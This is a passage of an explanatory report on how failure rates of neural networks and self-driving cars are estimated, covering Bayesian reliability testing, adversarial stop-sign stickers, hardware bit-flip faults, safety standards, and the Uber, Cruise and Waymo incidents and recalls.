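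Photographs are harder to test this way because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 250 divisions along each side, two dimensions give 62,500 cells and three give more than 15 million. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions. Zhao and colleagues therefore used another network to compress each digit to 8 numbers and each photograph to 16. They divided the compressed space into cells and examined only the most used ones, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. At 6.74 seconds per cell, examining the photograph cells would take about 43 hours on one machine. Zhao and colleagues didn't calculate an upper limit for either set.

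For CIFAR-10, the weighted failure rate was nearly three times the test error, because the network often failed on slightly altered copies of pictures. These failures belong in the estimate only if a camera would produce such copies. The method assumes that all small variations within a region are equally likely, but real variation comes from changes in light, angle and focus.

### Starting from what an assessor already believes

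Testing can be shorter if there is already good reason to trust the system. Bayesian inference combines what the assessor believed before testing, called the prior, with the test results. A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and an assessor who has to invent most of these probabilities may make the system look safer than it is. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues propose for networks, needs only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend, and fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

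Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a classifier fails at most once in 100,000 signs and has no opinion about the other 20%. The requirement is one failure in 10,000. In the worst case, the 80% belongs to a classifier that fails exactly once in 100,000 signs, and the 20% to one that fails just over once in 10,000, which barely misses the requirement and is therefore the hardest bad classifier to detect. After $n$ tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the classifier meets the requirement is at least

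$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

where $\theta$ is the earlier confidence of 80%, $\epsilon$ is 1 in 100,000 and $p$ is 1 in 10,000. The number of tests needed to reach 95% depends heavily on $\theta$.

| Earlier confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 80% | about 17,300 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |

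The ordinary formula required 29,956 tests. A strong prior can save most of them, while a weak one saves nothing. (The two kinds of 95% are different. Here it is how strongly the assessor believes the claim, and in the ordinary formula it describes how rarely a bad system would pass.)

The conclusion then depends on whether the assessor can justify the 80%. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the inputs lie along a line, and a proof shows that the network's answer stays the same within a short stretch around each tested input. If these stretches cover 99.999% of the line, the network is right throughout them, and every point is equally likely in use, then the network fails on at most one input in 100,000 on average. The assessor lowers the confidence from 100% to allow for mistakes in the proof software and for points whose true label differs from their neighbours'. Zhao and colleagues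 admit that choosing the right confidence level is an unsolved problem.

The example depends on the covered stretches containing no failures and covering nearly everything. That is feasible on a line, but in the space of photographs the proven regions would cover almost nothing. The assessor would have to rely on judgement or experience with similar networks, and the 80% would be much harder to defend.

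For ordinary software, a proof can justify some confidence that the program never fails. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar goal for networks, that the only errors left are unavoidable ones, such as those on pictures that people label differently from one another. Adversarial examples are so easy to find that few assessors could claim much confidence that a network has reached this goal.

The method is conservative only about the prior. The published versions still assume that tests are independent and that the operational profile stays the same. If the 17,300 tests are frames from 173 clips, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests, and the worst-case prior doesn't correct for that.

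### Inputs that somebody chooses

An operational profile describes normal use, so it gives almost no weight to inputs designed by an attacker. Suppose a classifier fails on one sign in 10,000, and someone then puts stickers on one sign in a million. If the stickers work 85% of the time, roughly as often as those of Eykholt and colleagues, they raise the overall failure rate by less than 1%. But cars that approach a sign with stickers will misread it 85% of the time.

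An attacker can also change the profile as soon as an attack works. Once a successful pattern is public, other people can print it, and the old shares no longer apply. Running more random tests doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes assessment testing from debug testing. Assessment testing samples inputs in proportion to how often they occur in use, while debug testing looks for as many failures as possible. If debug testing finds 50 failures in 100 attempts, this doesn't mean that the system fails half the time in use. If assessment testing finds no failures, the system may still be easy to attack.

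Dong and colleagues think it is more useful in practice to know what share of the inputs near a photograph make the network fail than whether any do, since every application tolerates some risk. That is reasonable for a system that only has to cope with weather and wear. Where an attack is likely, the developer needs to make a separate claim that states what the attacker may change and by how much, and to search hard for failures within those limits.

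### Rare failures of language models

A popular language model answers so many questions that even very rare failures happen every day. Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,000 typical requests and finds no dangerous answers. At 95% confidence, this supports an upper limit of about 1 dangerous answer per 1,000 requests. If the model then handles a million requests a day, the result is compatible with nearly 1,000 dangerous answers daily. To support a limit of one a day, the developer would need about three million independent tests with no dangerous answers, and every answer would have to be judged correctly.

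Running the same request many times is easier than testing different requests, but it can't replace that testing. A model that passes a task once will often pass it every time, so repeated runs provide good evidence about that task but little about others.

Language models offer a shortcut that a single label from an image classifier doesn't. They assign a probability to each possible next word, so a tester can multiply these probabilities to find the chance of a particular sentence without waiting for the model to write it. If a harmful reply has ten words, each with a 25% chance of following the words before it, the model has about a one-in-a-million chance of writing that reply. A developer could calculate this for many requests and weight the results by how common each request is, much as Zhao and colleagues weight their cells.

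The tester has to specify the harmful sentence in advance, though, and the same instructions can be worded in countless ways. Adding up the probabilities of a few known sentences therefore gives only a lower limit on the risk. The estimate can also be far too low if one unusual request causes most of the harm and the tester's sample leaves it out.

### Faults in the hardware

In the failures described so far, the network's arithmetic was correct even though its answer was wrong. But neutrons in the atmosphere sometimes strike a chip and change a stored number or the result of a calculation. Engineers often simulate this by flipping a single bit, a 0 or 1 in the computer's memory, and checking whether the network's answer changes. The simulation assumes that real faults also change a single bit, which physical experiments can test.

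Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, exposed graphics processors to neutron beams while they ran networks that detect objects in pictures. The beams were about 100 million times as intense as natural radiation at ground level, so the tests were equivalent to more than 380,000 years of normal operation. The researchers called an error critical if it changed which objects the network found or how it labelled them.

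One neutron often corrupted many results at once. Graphics processors carry out calculations in groups of 32, and a fault in the part that controls a group can corrupt all 32 results. The researchers therefore simulated four kinds of fault in the network YOLOv3: one flipped bit, one value replaced by a random number, a group of 32 values replaced by random numbers, and a group of 32 values replaced by zeros.

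The mixture of all four faults caused 8.66 times as many critical errors as flipped bits alone when numbers were stored in 32 bits, and 3.53 times as many when they were stored in 16. The mixture's results came close to those from the beam, so the usual simulation, which only flips bits, had greatly understated the danger. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers ran their simulations on video frames that had already led to critical errors in the beam.

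The beam tests also showed a limit of error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits. In YOLOv1, an older network, 8% of undetected output errors were critical without this protection and 61% were critical with it. The share rose because the protection mostly removed harmless errors, while faults in parts of the chip it doesn't cover still caused output errors.

In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (2022), Laskar, Rahman and colleagues compared the mistakes hardware faults cause with the mistakes networks make without such faults. They grouped classes of objects by how a self-driving car should react to them. Mistaking a bus for a cab is fairly harmless because the car would brake for either, but mistaking a bus for an albatross is safety-critical. To simulate hardware faults, they flipped bits at random while networks classified pictures.

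Between 96% and 99% of the flipped bits did not change the label. When the label did change, the mistake was safety-critical in about 37% of cases on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 26% on ImageNet. These shares were 2.3 and 4.1 times those for the networks' ordinary mistakes. In an ordinary mistake, a network usually confuses similar things, but a flipped bit can change a number so much that the label is unrelated to the picture. Laskar and colleagues simulated only single flipped bits, and the neutron beam results suggest that real faults could be worse.

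Laskar and colleagues conclude that networks in safety-critical systems probably need protection from hardware faults. However, the factor of 4.1 measures how bad the mistakes are, not how many there are. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues saw fewer than one error in 1,000 runs in the beam, equivalent to fewer than one in 100 billion runs under natural conditions. At 30 frames a second, one processor would have at most about one such error in a million hours. The ImageNet networks that Laskar and colleagues tested got 20% to 30% of photographs wrong even without a hardware fault.

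Hardware faults start to matter when the requirement is very strict. For road vehicles, Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit of one failure in 100 million hours of driving. Hardware that caused one error in a million hours could exceed that limit a hundredfold, even if the network never made a mistake.

### What standards ask for

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets for four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a system that acts only on occasional demands must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the standard's table of how much failure-free operation each level requires. The highest level requires 300,000 demands without failure for 95% confidence. This is about ten times the 29,956 calculated above because the table uses the strict end of the level's range, one failure in 100,000 demands.

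For systems in continuous use, the highest level requires three billion hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340,000 years of operation for a single device. The table is non-binding guidance, and the standard states that such high reliability is very hard to demonstrate through failure-free operation.

In civil aviation, by contrast, the software standard DO-178C requires developers to follow a strict process and check that the program meets its requirements. It gives no guidance on predicting failure rates, and doesn't allow them to be derived from how carefully a program was developed. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed under this standard or its predecessor failed to meet its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

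This record is hard to apply to networks, because training photographs replace the written requirements and describe the task incompletely.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and the article lists adversarial examples among the attacks they should guard against. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a number of tests.

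Where the rules give no number, developers can present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. For the sign classifier, the case would have to include how many different signs the testers used, how they chose them, and on which roads and in which seasons the signs were filmed. An assessor could then see that 30,000 correctly classified frames came from only 300 signs, all filmed in summer, and limit the claim accordingly.

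## What have the failures of self-driving cars shown?

A self-driving car contains networks that detect and classify objects, and software that predicts where the objects will go and controls the brakes. Some cars carry a person whose job is to watch the road. A wrong label leads to harm only if the other software and any person watching fail to compensate for it. After two serious accidents, investigators used the cars' records to reconstruct what each part did, often to a tenth of a second.

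### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph with one employee behind the wheel. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, published a record of how the system classified the woman and predicted her path.

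| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
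| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The failure was therefore due as much to a missing design requirement as to a network's mistake.

The crash might have been avoided despite the wrong labels, because the sensors had detected something in the road more than five seconds earlier. But each time the label changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and predicted her path from the new label alone. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane normally continue along it, whereas a record of her positions would have shown her moving steadily sideways towards the car. The changing labels were also a sign that the classification was uncertain, but the car did not slow down for her.

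The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it was designed to wait another second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph. It had been 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and we calculate that it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet without exceeding Uber's own limits on braking.

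Uber's system also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The Volvo braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The last safeguard was the employee, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the recordings of what its operators did. The NTSB calls such inattention a typical effect of automation. If so, one can't treat the system's and the operator's failures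 as independent and multiply their rates, because people watch less carefully when they seldom have to intervene.

Before the fatal crash, Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. In the preceding 18 months, they had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. Neither figure indicated the risk of the fatal crash. The useful number would have been how often someone had crossed in front of one of the cars at night, away from a crosswalk, and that was surely far smaller than 50,000.

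### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. In a filing with a California regulator, Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

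Exponent traced the dragging to a mistake about where the car had hit her. Just before impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the neighbouring lane. The collision software therefore registered an impact on the car's side. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over after a side impact. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error kept the software from recognising this. The car drove on about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

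The dragging resulted from an error in the estimate of the pedestrian's position and from a design that let the car move before anyone had established where she was. Better classification would not have prevented it. The network classified her only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, but the collision software treated any unclassified small object as a possible person. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident.

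It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) used figures from the same report to argue that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented it. At that moment she was 21.5 feet ahead and the car was travelling at 18.4 mph. To stop in that distance, the car would have had to decelerate at about 0.5 g if the brakes acted at once, about 0.8 g after a delay of 0.3 seconds, and more than 1 g, roughly the limit for tyres on a dry road, after 0.4 seconds. The car sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane. Most drivers need up to 1.5 seconds, but half a second was still too slow to prevent the collision.

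The car could also have prepared earlier. Koopman points out that it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a network had predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react if something unexpected happened. Nearly five seconds before impact, the system's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian already crossed, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them.

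Cruise had no employee in the car. Its remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already dragging the pedestrian. Koopman thinks Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early, and that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact too. He also thinks the car should have waited for the remote assistants before moving again.

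By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise played or tried to play a video that showed it, but did not mention it aloud. A poor internet connection disrupted the video in several of the meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors, found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but its lawyers had not interviewed the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present events as favourably as possible.

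Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Anyone counting failures from those reports would have recorded a collision that another driver started and missed the part that Cruise's own system was responsible for. A company that reports its own accidents has a reason to understate its system's failures, whereas errors in a test's answer key can raise or lower the score.

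### Stop signs on commercial cars

Attacks on stop signs work less well on real cars than in the laboratory, probably partly because commercial sign recognition systems, unlike Uber's software, keep a record of what they have detected. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports tests on four car models from leading brands, in which only two of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

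Once the system detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If a sticker hides the sign in 85% of detection attempts and the attempts are independent, it will hide the sign in 20 attempts out of 20 only about 4% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure would be higher. Still, when the researchers included the memory in their calculations, the success rates of some attacks fell from around 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

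The memory protects against missed signs but doesn't improve the network itself, and if the network detects a sign that isn't there, the system will store that too. The tests covered driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, so they provide little evidence about driverless taxis. But they do show that one can't infer how often a car will miss a stop sign from how often a network misreads single pictures of it.

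### One flaw in every car

Accidents like those in Tempe and San Francisco are rare, so recalls are better evidence of whether failures form patterns. For a driverless taxi, a recall usually means new software for every car in the fleet. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has issued several.

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, but Waymo's self-driving cars sometimes drove past. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports 20 such incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta by early December 2025. Waymo gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week, so the failure rate per ride was low. The rate per encounter with a stopped school bus must have been much higher, because most rides don't involve one.

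Waymo's first repairs did not solve the problem. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district counted at least five violations after Waymo told the district about a fix. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether a software update from late 2025 had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo installed the update.

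Flooded roads led to another recall in May 2026. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could slow down for standing water but fail to stop. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) describes two incidents in San Antonio that April, including one in which a creek swept away an empty car. Cameras also recorded Waymo cars stalling on a flooded street in Austin. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that regulators estimated all of them had the defect.

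The next recall concerned freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, and says that Waymo stopped using freeways while it worked on a fix. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a post on a car enthusiasts' website about Waymo's filings, lists 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November that year. None caused a collision, but California barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

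A second recall filed at the same time followed a crash in May 2026. A police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car drove into the junction and hit another vehicle. As in Tempe, the car responded to what it could detect at that moment but made too little use of what it had detected shortly before.

These failures cluster around particular situations, and the same failure appears in different cars and cities because the cars run the same software. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and the recalls do not show that Waymo's cars do so more often. But human drivers' lapses are mostly independent of one another, so their number stays fairly steady from week to week.

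Suppose 3,000 drivers each meet one stopped school bus a week and illegally pass one in 1,000. They will commit about three violations in an average week, and more than ten in a week only about once in 65 years. Now suppose 3,000 identical cars replace the drivers. One software version in 50 has a flaw that makes the cars pass 5% of stopped buses, and the other versions never pass any. If every version is in use for equally long, the long-run average is still three violations a week. But most versions cause none, while the flawed one causes about 150 a week until somebody notices.

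A fleet of such cars could run 20 software versions without a violation and still have the flaw in the next, since there is a 67% chance that none of the first 20 is flawed. For a flaw of this kind, the number of versions tested matters more than the number of miles driven, although real versions share most of their software and so are not independent samples.

Shared software also lets a company correct a whole fleet faster than anyone could correct thousands of human drivers. Waymo had sent an interim update to every affected car by 20 April, the day the creek swept one of them away. But this update mainly restricted where and when the cars could drive in bad weather. The school bus incidents show that an update meant to fix how the cars drive can fail across a whole fleet.

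### What the mileage can settle

Hong and colleagues recommend measuring a self-driving car's use in miles driven. They also describe studies of Californian test data that counted each disengagement as a failure. A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. The number of disengagements depends on how cautious the person is, so most comparisons with human drivers use crashes, injuries or deaths.

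Deaths are the hardest to compare because they are so rare. Kalra and Paddock made a well-known calculation from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate $r$ per mile, and deaths occur independently, it will drive $m$ miles without a death with probability $e^{-rm}$. Setting this equal to 5%, as for any failure-free test, gives

$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

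A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably have a death before reaching that distance. With one death, it would need to drive about 435 million miles in total to show the same thing. If a fleet's death rate equaled the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

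Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week. If the average trip were five miles long, the fleet would cover 2.5 million miles a week. At that rate, it would need about two years to drive 275 million miles and almost 70 years to drive 8.8 billion.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers on injuries much sooner. BGR reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of crashes behind the percentages and on which human drivers Waymo chose for comparison.

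A fleet can drive enough miles to show that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers while still showing little about whether it causes fewer deaths. If, to use invented figures, human drivers have one injury crash every 500,000 miles on the streets a fleet uses, they would have 100 over 50 million miles. If the fleet has 20, that is a reduction of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 69% to 88%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But human drivers would cause only about 0.5 deaths on average over the same distance, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would still have a 58% chance of causing none.

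The interval accounts only for chance. If comparable human drivers would have had 70 injury crashes instead of 100, the reduction would be 71%. A national average includes drunk drivers, old cars and country roads, while a driverless taxi operates in selected cities and may stay off the roads in a storm. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. An independent study would therefore have to match roads, times of day and kinds of crash before comparing totals.

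People who compare a self-driving car with a human driver can also change the standard partway through an argument. Koopman argues that Exponent does this in its analysis of the Cruise crash, treating the car as a highly capable robot when it accelerates towards a pedestrian based on a prediction, but comparing it with an ordinary driver when it fails to avoid her. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company said, according to Motor1, that the car had braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a much higher speed. The comparison may be right, but it depends on Waymo's assumptions about such a driver, and two federal agencies are investigating the crash.

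The San Francisco accident was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and one injury is too few to establish a rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about one injury per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million miles.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that happened to cause no crash. The eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes would not appear in an injury count. A fleet could have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have a flaw that will eventually kill somebody, so the crash statistics and the recalls don't contradict each other.

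### Old miles and new software

All these calculations assume that the fleet keeps driving in the same way and in the same places, but companies change both, often for good reasons. Fortune (2019) reports that after the Tempe crash, Uber told investigators its new software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, the new system was less dangerous than the old failure rate implied. But Uber had already studied this accident, so its claim is weaker evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

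If a company adds up its miles across software updates, it assumes that no update has made anything worse. Suppose the fleet covers 2.5 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, so each version drives 15 million miles. At the invented human rate, there would be 30 injury crashes over that distance, enough to detect a large change for the worse. There would be only 0.16 deaths, so each version would be replaced before anyone could measure its death rate directly.

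Expanding to new cities similarly weakens the evidence, because it changes the mix of conditions the cars drive in. Millions of miles in dry Phoenix provide little evidence of how the cars will handle flooded roads in San Antonio. Waymo had expanded to about a dozen cities by May 2026. Total mileage can grow quickly while the cars' experience of a particular hazard remains limited.
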